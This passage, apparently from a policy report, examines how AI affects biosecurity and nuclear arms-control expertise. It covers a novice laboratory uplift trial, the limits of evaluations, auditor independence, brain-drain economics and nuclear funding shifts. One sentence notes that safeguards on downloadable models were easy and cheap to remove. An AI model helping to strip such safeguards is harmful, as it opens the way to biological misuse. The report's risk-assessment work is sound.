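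Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). The difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people worse, but the trial could also have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the expected number of finishers in the AI group would have been nine or ten, and a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36 per cent of the time.

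The researchers had planned for many more successes, assuming rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. When they surveyed subject specialists and experienced forecasters, the predictions were 12 and 27 per cent. The experts therefore predicted the result poorly, which is a good argument for paying for trials.

The other results favoured AI slightly. About 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a statistical analysis added after they saw the low completion rates, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may not have helped at all, but a very large benefit is unlikely.

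Participants' records suggest that the help was modest because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and because 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

The trial was easier in some ways than a real attack, because an attacker would have to find a laboratory and obtain the materials. It is also out of date, since models have improved a good deal since mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The result is strong evidence that a high test score does not translate directly into success in the laboratory, but it cannot show that today's models are safe.

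### Have the tests dwelt too much on novices?

Moulange suspects that developers focused their tests on novices partly because undergraduates are cheap and easy to recruit. In 2024 he and his colleagues sorted possible attackers into five groups, from novices, through highly skilled individuals, to organisations of increasing ability. They expected AI to help the middle groups most, because most novices would fail even with help and the most capable state programmes could already cause terrible harm without it.

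Moulange compares biology with programming, where AI tools have helped professional software engineers much more than people who have never written code. He also points to Anthropic's own studies of people with doctoral-level training. AI gave them no clear advantage in early 2025, but by the end of the year those using Claude Opus 4.5 did much better, reaching about the level Anthropic had set in advance as critical. He concedes that the samples were small. Hong and colleagues add that most public studies with human participants have tested planning or finding information, not laboratory work.

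The trial fits Moulange's argument in one respect. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to spot a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question, while a trained biologist could do both. They found no sign that participants with more biology experience gained more from AI, but they had recruited only people with very little laboratory experience, so they could hardly have seen the effect Moulange describes.

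There is still a case for testing novices, because they far outnumber trained biologists and even a small increase in their chances of success could matter. Moulange wants to keep those tests but stop them from crowding out tests of skilled people.

Trials with skilled participants would require many more specialists. Each participant in the novice trial could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. If 153 postdoctoral biologists each attended that many, they would spend nearly 24,000 hours in total, or about 13 years of full-time work. Developers could run smaller trials, but these would reliably detect only very large effects.

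### How long will AI testing need specialists?

Donoughe doubts that specialists can keep writing useful test questions for long. So far, scientists have written the questions and other scientists have checked the answers. Once models outperform the best scientists, nobody will be able to write a reliable answer key. Scores will also bunch near the top, so a test will no longer show which of two strong models is better. SecureBio has responded with World Class Biology, a much harder test on which experts score under 15 per cent, but this only postpones the problem.

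He also believes tacit knowledge matters less than most scientists think. In SecureBio's experience, scientists overestimate both their own abilities and how hard it would be to write down what they know. He wants people to prepare for AI doing nearly all of a scientist's intellectual work, though he does not regard this as certain.

The novice trial partly supports both sides of this argument. Researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult without a mentor, but more than half of the people with only the internet managed it, which supports Donoughe. However, hardly anyone in either group completed the core sequence, so some of the know-how involved was evidently hard to learn from a screen.

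Donoughe's preferred solution is to have a model predict the outcome of an experiment, which scientists then compare with the actual result. According to Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI has built a small test of this kind from 21 unpublished results supplied by seven academics. The academics did not need to know more than the model, because they only had to do the experiments. Donoughe admits that this method will not work for a new theory or research direction, whose value may take years to become clear.

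Demand would then shift from people who write questions to people who run laboratories. The ABC-Bench experiment suggests that robots may eventually do some of the laboratory work too, but someone will still have to decide which experiments are safe and worth doing.

Judging the overall threat is harder to automate. Guerra says it is difficult even to assess how a model might help an attacker, since it could motivate them as well as give technical advice. Researchers therefore have to estimate the threat from partial tests. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told The Irish Times that scientists had not yet agreed on how much risk AI poses in biology. A more capable model might improve the analysis, but officials would probably still want to hear from people they could question and hold responsible.

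Moulange worries that simplistic stories about an all-powerful AI put off people who have studied real biological weapons programmes for decades. These specialists know how states hid their programmes and why some attempts failed, which a test of laboratory knowledge does not cover.

Policy work may last even longer, because much of the protection against an attack does not depend on the model. Guerra's team proposed four layers of defence: controlling access to information, screening orders for genetic material, detecting misuse early, and responding quickly while tracing the attacker. Only the first mainly concerns AI developers. Her team also found that removing safeguards from models anyone can download was easy and cheap. A perfect review before release would not have prevented that, so biosecurity specialists would still have the other layers to work on.

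Writing questions therefore looks like the least secure of the specialists' jobs. It is also the easiest to do alongside another job, so if it disappeared, fewer people would be out of work than the number of contributors might suggest.

### Working for the company under test

Specialists inside an AI company can influence a model much earlier than outsiders can. SecureBio first saw GPT-6.2 Astra about three weeks before its release, when OpenAI had already finished most of the work. An employee can raise a concern during training and may also see how customers behave. At Google DeepMind, for example, Dawn Bloxwich leads a team that investigates suspicious activity on the company's models. Outside evaluators rarely see this activity.

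One objection is that these specialists help judge their employer's products. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s job ads read like a threat assessment* argues that the companies building the most dangerous capabilities are also deciding how to contain them. A specialist who thinks a model needs another month of testing may have to persuade managers worried about a competitor. Companies seldom publish their internal disagreements, so outsiders don't know how often specialists lose these arguments.

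*The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, criticises developers' testing as mostly voluntary, inconsistent between companies and vulnerable to competitive pressure. It proposes that the US government license private auditors to enforce safeguards, using official technical standards. Specialists inside the companies would still be useful, but they would no longer make the final judgement.

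Outside evaluators are not completely independent. Developers decide whether they get access, which versions they can test and when. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, supported SecureBio's virology test and helped fund the novice trial. It also had a representative on the trial's advisory board, which authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main measure of success before the trial began, so it would have been hard to change afterwards. SecureBio says it chooses its own methods and checks its reviews against a published standard for independent assessments.

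Licensing auditors would work only if governments had people who could tell a good audit from a bad one. Britain's AI Security Institute has virologists and biosecurity experts, but its job advertisements don't give their number or previous employers.

The American evidence comes from one person's career. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Guerra says she built up the federal government's ability to test AI models for national security risks while at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. She has since left government for RAND, not for an AI company. The Next Web claims that expertise sits inside companies, citing a figure that fewer than one in a hundred AI PhDs go into government, but that figure doesn't cover biologists. No known count compares the number of biosecurity specialists in AI companies with the number in government.

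Britain is now spending more on both testing and biological defence. In October 2026 the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. *Great Britain*, the St Kitts Nevis Observer's report of the announcement, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, mostly in computing, model credits and technical support. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports another 120 million for AISI. The article gives this figure in euros, but it is almost certainly in pounds.

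The lab plans to recruit from industry and universities, so it may compete with AISI for the same biologists. Its first projects are to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. It does not plan to start by testing AI models, so its dependence on OpenAI and Anthropic is less worrying than it would be at AISI, which evaluates the models those companies sell.

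## What is lost when specialists change field?

A list of departures is poor evidence that AI governance has drained arms control and biosecurity of expertise, because some of the people would have left anyway and others have able successors. Economists who study emigration have the same problem. *Brain drain or brain gain?* (Batista, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that when doctors leave a country with poor health care, their departure may have made the care worse, the poor conditions may have driven them out, or political instability may have caused both.

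Nobody has measured what is lost when arms control or biosecurity specialists change field. The closest evidence comes from studies of mathematicians, biomedical scientists and migrants, whose jobs are quite different.

### Telling a drain from ordinary turnover

A simple formula shows what one would need to know:

L = M × s × (1 − r)

L is the loss to the old field, measured in full-time equivalents. M is the number of specialists who move into AI governance, s is the share of them who would otherwise have stayed, and r is the share of their posts that employers fill with someone equally able.

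In an invented example, 20 specialists move. Half of them would otherwise have stayed in their field (s = 0.5), and employers refill 60 per cent of the posts with equally able people (r = 0.6). The field loses the work of 20 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 4 people. If all 20 had held senior posts that are hard to refill, r might be only 0.1, and the field would lose the work of 20 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 9 people.

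The hardest number to find is s, because even the people who moved may not know what they would otherwise have done. An official forced out by a new administration, as reportedly happened at BIS, would have left even without AI employers. The answer also depends on the period considered. If a biodefence worker would have changed jobs within three years anyway, the field loses at most three years of their work.

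Estimating r is also difficult because employers often hire from each other. If a think tank replaces its missile expert with one from a university, the university then has a vacancy. The field replaces the person it lost only when someone from outside the field fills the last vacancy in the chain. Delays add to the loss. In the first example, six of the ten people who would have stayed had able successors. If each successor started nine months late, the field lost another four and a half years of work in total.

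The formula can also miss jobs that funders cut to pay for AI work. An analyst who loses her nuclear grant this way and then joins an AI company could not have kept her old job, so a careless count would record no loss. The count would have to include the jobs cut as well as the resignations.

### Scarce posts and scarce people

The size of the loss usually depends on whether a field is short of jobs or of capable people. If a nonprofit can afford one biosecurity analyst and has 30 good applicants, one of them can replace an analyst who leaves. But if only five people in the country can do a job and all five are already doing it, a departure leaves a position unfilled. A higher salary would only move the vacancy to another employer, at least until someone had trained a sixth person.

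Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Cognitive Mobility*, used a model of American mathematics that covers both situations. Leaving aside what researchers learn from each other, output is proportional to

K^α × N^(1 − α)

where K stands for faculty posts and other resources, N is the number of mathematicians, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of resources in producing research. Suppose a tenth of the people leave and the resources stay the same. If α is 0.9, because resources are the main constraint, output falls by about 1 per cent. If α is 0.1, it falls by about 9 per cent. These values of α are invented, but they show how differently two fields could respond to the same number of departures.

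If employers abolish the vacant posts and resources also fall by 10 per cent, output falls by the full 10 per cent whatever the value of α. A departure therefore opens a place only if the employer keeps funding the post. Borjas and Doran's full model also includes the benefit researchers get from one another's ideas, which would make all these losses somewhat larger.

Many graduates may compete for each junior job in a field while employers struggle to find anyone who has led an inspection or negotiated a treaty. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 15 junior and 5 senior specialists move, and that half of each group would otherwise have stayed. Employers refill 90 per cent of the junior posts but only 10 per cent of the senior ones. The field loses 15 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.75 of a person's work from the junior moves and 5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 2.25 from the senior moves, so the senior specialists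 account for three-quarters of the loss although they are only a quarter of those who moved.

An employer can sometimes fill a senior post by promoting somebody, which passes the vacancy down to a level with plenty of applicants. This works only if the field hired enough junior people ten or fifteen years earlier. Pacific Forum describes nuclear policy as a field with few junior openings, so it may be short of experienced people later.

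Specialists who add AI to their existing jobs stay in the old field but spend fewer hours on it. If 20 of them each spend one day a week on AI, that adds up to the work of four full-time people, as much as the field lost from the 20 job changes in the first example. The loss is smaller if some of that time would have gone to other things, or if an AI grant pays for an assistant. But a missing day each week does not create a vacancy, so the employer is unlikely to advertise for someone to cover it.

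### What happens to people who change subject

A move can also waste skill if the specialist is less useful in the new field than in the old one. Research on scientists suggests that this is common. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) examined millions of papers and patents. It measured how far each paper was from its author's earlier work by comparing the journals it cited with those the author had cited before. About 7.4 per cent of the papers closest to the author's earlier work ranked among the most-cited 5 per cent in their field and year, compared with 2.2 per cent of those furthest from it. This penalty had grown over five decades, and it also appeared among scientists who turned to COVID-19.

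Changing discipline can disadvantage even people who have barely started. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that doctoral applicants do worse in admissions when they apply outside their original discipline. A reference from someone who publishes in the new discipline appears to remove about three-quarters of this disadvantage. Those who switch and enrol are less likely to graduate than other students and no more likely to produce exceptional research. The finding about references fits experienced applicants' complaint that AI safety recruiters look for familiarity with the AI safety community. A good reference from someone in AI governance might help a virologist as much as another year of laboratory experience.

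*Become a better you* (2021), by contrast, compares scientists' early and late papers and finds that those who changed direction most also gained most in impact. This is only a correlation, since the scientists who switched may have been unusually able or may have chosen subjects that were growing anyway. Those who switched and then gave up research may not have published enough to be included. A specialist who moves into AI is also joining a growing subject, so wider attention to their work would not prove that they had become more useful.

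Grants alone rarely persuade scientists to move far. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, studied competitions in which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set aside $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. He inferred from scientists' decisions to apply how much funding they would want to change direction. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) puts the price of a 30 per cent change at roughly $4 million, more than any common NIH grant provides. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) explains that a topic's similarity to a scientist's past work mattered much more than money. Being in the top 1 per cent for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

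Myers also compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning funding differed because of NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their work was closer to the topic NIH wanted, but both effects faded after four to five years. If policy specialists behave similarly, AI employers will mostly attract people whose work is already close to AI, as Favaro's was, and specialists on short AI grants may return to their old subjects.

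The $4 million is not comparable with an AI company's salary offer, because a grant pays for research and the scientist usually keeps the same job. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) finds that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may outweigh the extra cost.

Borjas and Doran studied mathematicians whom competition pushed out of their subject. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, about a third of them to the United States. They had specialised in areas such as differential equations, so Americans in those areas suddenly had many new competitors, while other Americans had hardly any. Borjas and Doran followed both groups through a database of 711,497 papers by American mathematicians. After 1992, those who had started out in the ten main Soviet fields became about 12 percentage points more likely, relative to their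 colleagues, to publish outside those fields. Mathematicians in the rest of the world shifted similarly, by about 9 points, although fewer émigrés joined them relative to their numbers. Competition may therefore explain only part of the American change.

Switching fields took longer after the influx. Americans who had started in a Soviet-style field published their first paper outside those fields an average of 5.1 years after their previous paper, up from 2.3. Borjas and Doran think congestion may have contributed, since many people were trying to move at once. Specialists who all enter AI governance within a few years might face the same problem.

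The most productive mathematicians were the least likely to leave the crowded fields. Arms control may be more likely to lose its best people, because AI employers can identify them and offer them more money, whereas the mathematicians who moved were mostly escaping competition.

Newcomers to mathematics changed direction more than established researchers did. Soviet-style fields fell from 32.0 to 25.1 per cent of first papers, but only from 33.4 to 31.6 per cent of all papers by established mathematicians. If AI has a similar effect on arms control and biosecurity, much of the change will happen among graduates.

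An arms control specialist who starts writing AI evaluations has to learn a technical literature and find new colleagues, as a mathematician does in a new field. But citations are a poor measure of policy advice, and a former official's contacts in government may be as useful in the new job as in the old one. The mathematicians could also change topic without changing employer, so they were closer to specialists who add AI to their existing work than to those who resign.

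These studies are therefore better evidence that specialists tend to lose more the further they move from their original field than evidence of how much any policy specialist would lose. A virologist who writes virology questions for an AI developer has hardly changed subject, while a missile inspector who starts auditing AI training runs has a great deal to learn.

### Could departures attract newcomers?

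Economists used to treat the emigration of graduates mainly as a loss. IZA World of Labor's *The brain drain from developing countries* describes the early view, in which a country lost scarce skills, the public money spent on the graduates' education, and the taxes they would have paid. Governments also pay to train inspectors and weapons scientists, so the comparison holds for training costs. However, an American official who joins an AI company in San Francisco still pays American taxes, so the government doesn't lose that revenue.

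More recent research suggests that the chance to emigrate can lead more people to train. Between 2000 and 2006, when the United States offered more visas to foreign nurses, 26,835 nurses left the Philippines for the United States, but 113,775 new nurses qualified in the Philippines, a net gain of 86,940. Batista and colleagues estimate that each additional departure led to nine new nurses, although these totals give a ratio of only about four.

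Batista and colleagues conclude that emigration is most likely to increase the number of skilled workers at home when leaving brings a large but uncertain rise in pay, colleges can take more students, and there are jobs for those who stay. AI developers' salaries are probably high enough to attract students to arms control and biosecurity, and the developers have few vacancies for weapons specialists, so students can't be sure of getting one. Training is a bigger obstacle. Universities can admit more biology students fairly quickly, but trainee nuclear inspectors need access to nuclear plants and supervision from experienced inspectors, who may themselves be leaving. Where posts are scarce, extra graduates would only add to the number of people waiting for one.

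The training must also be useful in both fields. A Filipino nurse who never got a visa could still work in a Philippine hospital, but a student who hopes for an AI job may study machine learning and skip arms control. Batista and colleagues raise the possibility that medical students might similarly train as surgeons for jobs abroad while their own country needs specialists in tropical diseases, though they found no causal studies of whether this happens.

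Even where departures eventually attract newcomers, they may harm the old field first. When graduates left the newer eastern members of the European Union, labour costs at home rose by 7 per cent and productivity fell by 6 per cent, but the effects faded as companies adjusted. An inspectorate might take longer to recover, because a recent graduate cannot replace an inspector with ten years' experience.

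Specialists who return can help their old field recover faster. When African scientists trained in the United States went home, the colleagues who had stayed published 12 per cent more. Specialists on fixed-term contracts at Google DeepMind could likewise bring back a working knowledge of AI, if their old field still had posts for them.

Keeping people from leaving would not necessarily solve a shortage. Across 53 African countries, higher emigration of doctors and nurses did not substantially reduce the number at home. Batista and colleagues suggest that poor living and working conditions in remote areas may be the greater obstacle to better health. An agency that cannot fill its posts because of low pay or bad management would still struggle to fill them if AI companies stopped hiring.

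### The data that would settle the question

Employers hold most of the necessary records. They would need to publish them for several years before and after 2022 and break them down by seniority.

| Data needed | What it would show | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Exits by destination | How many people moved to AI, and whether total departures rose | Some may work for a consultancy first and join an AI employer later |
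| Time to refill each post, and the successor's experience | How many posts found able successors, and how much work the field lost while they were empty | The successor may have left a gap elsewhere in the same field |
| Qualified applicants per post | Whether posts or people are scarce | Hundreds of applications may include few able candidates |
| Output, such as inspections completed or DNA orders screened | Whether the work suffered | Budgets, politics and demand also change output |

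Exit interviews would help show who would otherwise have stayed, especially if the interviewer asked when each person started looking for another job and what else they considered. People may give tactful answers, so their answers would be worth checking against the number who left in earlier years.

There would be strong evidence of a drain if total departures rose because of moves to AI, qualified applicants became scarcer, posts stayed empty for longer and output fell. If departures rose but able successors arrived within weeks, the field they left would have lost little. Average hiring times could still hide a problem, because 15 quick junior hires would make an employer's record look healthy even if five senior posts had been empty for a year.

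## Did AI draw people away from nuclear arms control?

The largest private funder of nuclear arms control decided to leave the field in early 2021, well before ChatGPT and the AI hiring that followed it. AI therefore cannot explain that decision, though it may have affected where people went once the money ran out. The funding figures come from counts of grants, which partly disagree. The evidence about people is weaker and comes from interviews, opinion articles and studies of the government's weapons workforce. There is no known count of how many nuclear policy specialists left or what jobs they took.

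### Why MacArthur left

The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation, an American grant-maker, had funded policy research, university programmes and unofficial talks between rival states since the 1980s. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* puts its support for nuclear security at $460 million over three decades. Its last big nuclear programme aimed to end production of the highly enriched uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Challenges*, an evaluation the foundation commissioned, Gienapp, Chew and colleagues (2020) counted 228 grants worth $100.8 million to 88 organisations between October 2014 and June 2020.

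The MacArthur Foundation announced its exit from nuclear security funding more than a year before ChatGPT's release, though accounts of the date differ by a few months. Energy Central's *MacArthur Foundation Awards $21 Million to 28 Groups* dates the announcement to February 2021 and says the foundation would leave after its 2023 grants. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) dates it to June 2021. Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, written in July 2021 after Politico had reported the news, says only that the board made the decision earlier that year.

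The foundation's own explanation was that it could not reach its goals. Gienapp and colleagues found that grantees had produced credible proposals, kept diplomatic channels open and contributed to a few national decisions, such as the closure of a plutonium plant in South Carolina. But they saw no clear route to the two main goals, a stable system of nuclear agreements by 2025 and a treaty on weapons material by 2030. The United States had meanwhile withdrawn from the Iran nuclear deal and two arms control treaties. At the start of the Biden administration, Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater told grantees in *Impactful Grantees and Political Conditions* that success depended on politics, and that a new president would probably not be enough for the programme to meet its deadlines.

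Joan Rohlfing of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) emphasised changes inside the MacArthur Foundation. A new president was reviewing its priorities, and the officer who led its nuclear work had left, so nobody senior remained to defend the programme. She said the foundation preferred to spend the money on climate and social justice, and that a poor evaluation of one strategy could have led it to try a different nuclear strategy instead of leaving the field. Neither she nor MacArthur's staff gave AI as a reason.

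Other foundations had left the field before MacArthur. An opinion article in The Hill listed seven, including Ford, Rockefeller and Hewlett, and suggested that all of them had lost faith in gradual arms control. That suggestion is based on their departures, so it is weak evidence of why they left, but the article does show that the field had trouble keeping funders before AI competed for their money.

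### How much money the field lost

Estimates of MacArthur's share of private nuclear funding range from about 30 to 45 per cent. Rohlfing gave the higher figure and attributed it to MacArthur. Gross's 2026 Pacific Forum article, *The Quiet Erosion of Nuclear Expertise in an Age of Competing Crises*, gives roughly 30 per cent of a total of $40–50 million a year. Alexandra Toma, who has worked for a network of peace and security funders, estimated that MacArthur provided $15 million of $47 million, or 32 per cent.

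MacArthur's grant records support Toma's figure for the foundation itself. The $100.8 million averages $14.4 million a year over the seven calendar years from 2014 to 2020. The disagreement is therefore more likely to be about which years to include and how much other funders gave.

Gienapp and colleagues report that MacArthur became the largest nuclear funder in 2016 and that its share of the total grew as its programme expanded, so its share in a peak year would have been higher than its average. Rohlfing was also referring to funding for civil society groups, mainly in the United States, which may total less than Toma's figure. If that total was $33 million, MacArthur's $15 million would be 45 per cent of it. About a third is the better figure for the whole period, but 45 per cent could be right for some years or for American groups.

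All these shares may be too high, because the main database relies on what funders choose to report and leaves out anonymous donors.

Toma put the funding gap after MacArthur's exit at about $5 million a year. This is much less than MacArthur gave annually because Toma subtracted the roughly $10 million a year that a new funder, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, expected to give to nuclear work. MacArthur's farewell grants were also worth about $10 million a year, so Toma expected total funding to hold up until the end of 2023.

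| Situation | Calculation, in millions of dollars | Private nuclear funding a year |
|---|---|---|
| Before the exit | Toma's estimate | $47 million |
| After the exit, if Longview gives what it planned | 47 − 15 + 10 | $42 million |
| After the exit, without Longview | 47 − 15 | $32 million |

If employing one specialist costs $200,000 a year including overheads, private funding before the exit would have paid for 235 people. Toma's gap of $5 million would equal 25 jobs, and the full $15 million would equal 75. The $200,000 figure is invented, and organisations also spend grants on travel and events, but the calculation shows that this community is small enough for the loss of a few dozen people to matter a great deal.

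Some of the money has been replaced. In April 2025, Axios reported that a new group of funders led by the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a grant-making foundation, had $10.2 million to distribute over two years. That is $5.1 million a year, almost exactly the size of Toma's gap. But Longview is one of the backers and Carnegie was already a major nuclear funder, so Toma may have already counted part of the $10.2 million.

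The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) looked at ten long-established organisations that received $12.8 million in farewell grants. Nearly half had found at least some replacement funding. Most were anxious but hopeful about the future, a couple felt confident, and a couple thought their organisation or the field was in crisis.

### Who left the policy community

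In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, Toma predicted that the loss of MacArthur's grants would cause a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain" from the nuclear field. Nuclear organisations had been just as alarmed the previous summer. In *'A big blow'*, Tierney (2021) wrote "with considerable urgency" about MacArthur's decision, which ended more than two decades of support for his organisation, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Organisations that need new donors have a reason to stress the damage, but they were clearly worried about money before AI companies were competing for their staff.

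By February 2024 MacArthur had wound down several programmes. Grantees told Inside Philanthropy, for its article *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*, that the nuclear field was in the most trouble because it had so few other funders.

The best evidence about departures comes from the MacArthur Foundation's final evaluation. The evaluators interviewed 68 people between December 2022 and July 2024, starting just after ChatGPT's release. A few grantees said that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. Interviewees also said that the same people had led the field for decades and that newcomers struggled to establish themselves.

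The published summary does not mention recruitment by AI companies. If those companies had been hiring large numbers of nuclear analysts, someone would probably have brought it up in 20 months of interviews. But the evaluators were studying MacArthur's grants, not the careers of people who left, so they could easily have missed a handful of moves.

As a member of Pacific Forum's Young Leaders Program, Spencer Gross is closer to the experience of people starting out. He thinks the barriers to entering and staying in nuclear policy are growing for people in their twenties and thirties, and he partly blames a shift of money towards pandemics, AI and climate. But he gives no figures for that shift, and in MacArthur's case Rohlfing's account supports only the shift towards climate.

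Only a few arms control specialists, such as Favaro and Hersman, are publicly known to have moved into AI governance. Even if ten had moved, that would be fewer than the 25 to 75 jobs that MacArthur's exit might have eliminated, on the rough assumptions above.

The effects of AI hiring and lost nuclear funding are still hard to separate, because MacArthur's last nuclear grants ran out just as AI employers were expanding. An analyst who joined an AI company in 2024 may already have lost her nuclear job.

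### The much larger weapons workforce

Reports of a shortage of nuclear experts often concern people who build, maintain and guard weapons, not those who negotiate limits on them. McAllister (2026) studied the nuclear security workforce in *Securing the Future*, written for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. She reports that about 62,000 people work for the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, and its laboratories and plants. About 2,000 are federal employees and the rest are contractors. By comparison, Toma's $47 million might pay for a few hundred policy specialists.

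About 18 per cent of these 62,000 people can already retire, and more than half have worked at their site for less than five years. McAllister cites a 2022 RAND study that found many older and younger staff in the nuclear workforce but relatively few in mid-career. Such an imbalance takes decades to develop, so AI hiring after 2022 cannot be its main cause.

Median tenure at the laboratories, plants and other sites has fallen from 12 years to eight over the past five to ten years. That could mean more people are leaving, but tenure also falls when an employer hires many newcomers. In exit surveys, staff complained about slow promotion. They gave retirement as the main reason for leaving the plants and security sites, and pay as a secondary reason for leaving the laboratories, especially where housing was expensive.

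Competition from AI companies could be part of the pay problem. Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory, is within commuting distance of Silicon Valley, and Google DeepMind asked for experience with a US government laboratory when it advertised its nuclear vacancy. Jill Hruby, a former head of the NNSA, told Congress that her agency was competing with established and emerging industries for a limited number of people. McAllister, who describes her testimony, does not say how much of that competition came from AI.

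Annual turnover among the contractors rose above 10 per cent during the COVID-19 pandemic and has since returned to its earlier level. If AI companies were hiring laboratory staff in large numbers, turnover would probably have stayed high. They could still have hired a few people with rare skills without noticeably changing turnover, because 60 departures would be only 0.1 per cent of the contractor workforce.

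It is also unclear how many graduates in the field have chosen AI instead. One NNSA-sponsored training programme, run by 11 universities and five national laboratories, has supported 637 students since 2011. Of these, 48 per cent went on to jobs in nuclear security and 24 per cent went into other industries. Those in other industries could be working for AI companies, reactor builders or many other employers.

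Government decisions have had a more visible effect. In February 2025 the administration fired about 350 NNSA employees and then rehired them, and McAllister finds no lasting damage to the agency. The Air Force fared worse, losing experienced civilian nuclear experts after the 2025 cuts, which left military staff with gaps in their knowledge. A 2020 NNSA study estimated that the agency would need 2,369 federal employees by 2026, but its budget request for that year was for 2,003, about 15 per cent fewer.

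AI is also increasing demand for nuclear workers. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have signed agreements to reopen old nuclear power plants or build new reactors, partly to supply data centres. Those plants will need guards, engineers and cybersecurity staff, and may recruit them from the nuclear weapons complex. This could leave the weapons laboratories short of people, but it would not bring anyone into AI governance and might not affect the think tanks that work on arms control.

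### The end of New START

Arms control also lost some of the work that trains its specialists. The New START treaty expired in February 2026. According to Gross, this left the United States and Russia without formal limits on their long-range nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972. He argues that checking compliance with successive treaties trained generations of inspectors, analysts and diplomats, and that rebuilding their expertise would take years.

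The decline began before New START expired, because Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. Toma had warned in 2022 that the war in Ukraine made a replacement treaty unlikely. Relations between Washington and Moscow, not AI, explain this part of the decline.

A government can lose expertise even if nobody resigns. An inspector who no longer visits Russian missile bases will gradually forget how such visits work, and she will have no chance to train a successor. People still learn to inspect nuclear facilities through IAEA inspections, but measuring uranium at a civilian plant is different from counting deployed warheads at a military base.

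Foundations could not have prevented this loss, because they can pay an academic to study old inspection records, but only governments can agree to let inspectors onto their bases. If former New START inspectors now moved into AI governance, little current inspection work would be lost, but they would be harder to bring back if the United States and Russia negotiated a new treaty. Gross fears that the loss of experts will lead to further losses, since a country with fewer experts is less able to negotiate the treaties under which new ones would be trained.

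### Did nuclear funders switch to AI?

AI did not draw away the best-documented funders of nuclear arms control. MacArthur left for causes other than AI, and Carnegie stayed. Carnegie Corporation of New York describes itself as the largest remaining private funder of nuclear security, with more than 600 grants worth over $160 million in four decades. That is about $4 million a year, compared with about $15 million a year for MacArthur over three decades, before adjusting for inflation. Carnegie would have to give much more than its historical average to replace MacArthur's funding.

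Recent grants from Carnegie Corporation of New York suggest that AI has become one subject among several in nuclear philanthropy. The foundation says it gave 20 organisations a total of $8.2 million in one round, in grants of $300,000 to $800,000. The money paid for research on how AI and space technology affect nuclear risks, as well as crisis simulations, workshops to improve news coverage, and a programme for new nuclear security professionals.

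Eight of these grants came from a call for proposals by the funding group that Carnegie Corporation of New York set up in 2025. The corporation lists $680,000 for the Atlantic Council to work on deterrence and preventing escalation, and $190,000 for the Carnegie Endowment to work on relations between China and the West. A third project, at the Center for a New American Security, is about deterring Russia during a crisis elsewhere. These are all traditional nuclear policy subjects.

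The group also makes it easier for donors to support nuclear work without building their own programmes. Open Nuclear Network's *Reclaiming Relevance* explains that Carnegie collects the proposals and passes them to the other members, which each decide what to fund and may match one another's money. Open Nuclear Network is tied to one of the group's funders, so its praise is not independent. Still, the group has gained a member, the Global Challenges Foundation, and planned a second call for proposals for spring 2026.

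AI may still be taking money from nuclear work in a less visible way. A new donor worried about global catastrophes might have chosen nuclear risk in 2019 but AI safety in 2024. Nuclear organisations would not know they had missed a donation, and no grant database would record it. To find out, someone would have to ask new AI donors what else they had considered. Gross's claim that funding has shifted towards AI may be true of these donors, though it does not fit MacArthur.

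### Can AI keep nuclear specialists in work?

AI can also give nuclear specialists a reason to stay in their field. Firebreaks, a Carnegie-funded project on AI in nuclear operations, needs people who understand how governments control their weapons.

The money for Firebreaks comes from Carnegie, which already funded nuclear work. The grant shows that including AI in a proposal can help win nuclear funding, but it isn't evidence that AI donors are rescuing the nuclear field. Unless Carnegie's nuclear budget grows, other nuclear research may get less money.

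James McKeon, who works on Carnegie's nuclear grants, said that advanced technologies were "complicating and increasing the risks of nuclear conflict". If he is right, some of this work would be worth funding even without the current enthusiasm for AI. Interest in these risks also predates that enthusiasm. One cause of accidental war that Gienapp and colleagues listed in 2020 was new technology that shortens the time leaders have to decide on a nuclear response.

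Gross wants today's arms control specialists to connect their work with AI safety, climate science and global health, and finds a precedent in the 1990s. When the Cold War ended and governments worried less about a Soviet attack, some arms control scholars began to present their work as nonproliferation. Officials already cared about preventing Iraq or a terrorist group from getting a bomb, and these scholars kept their funding while the wider field shrank.

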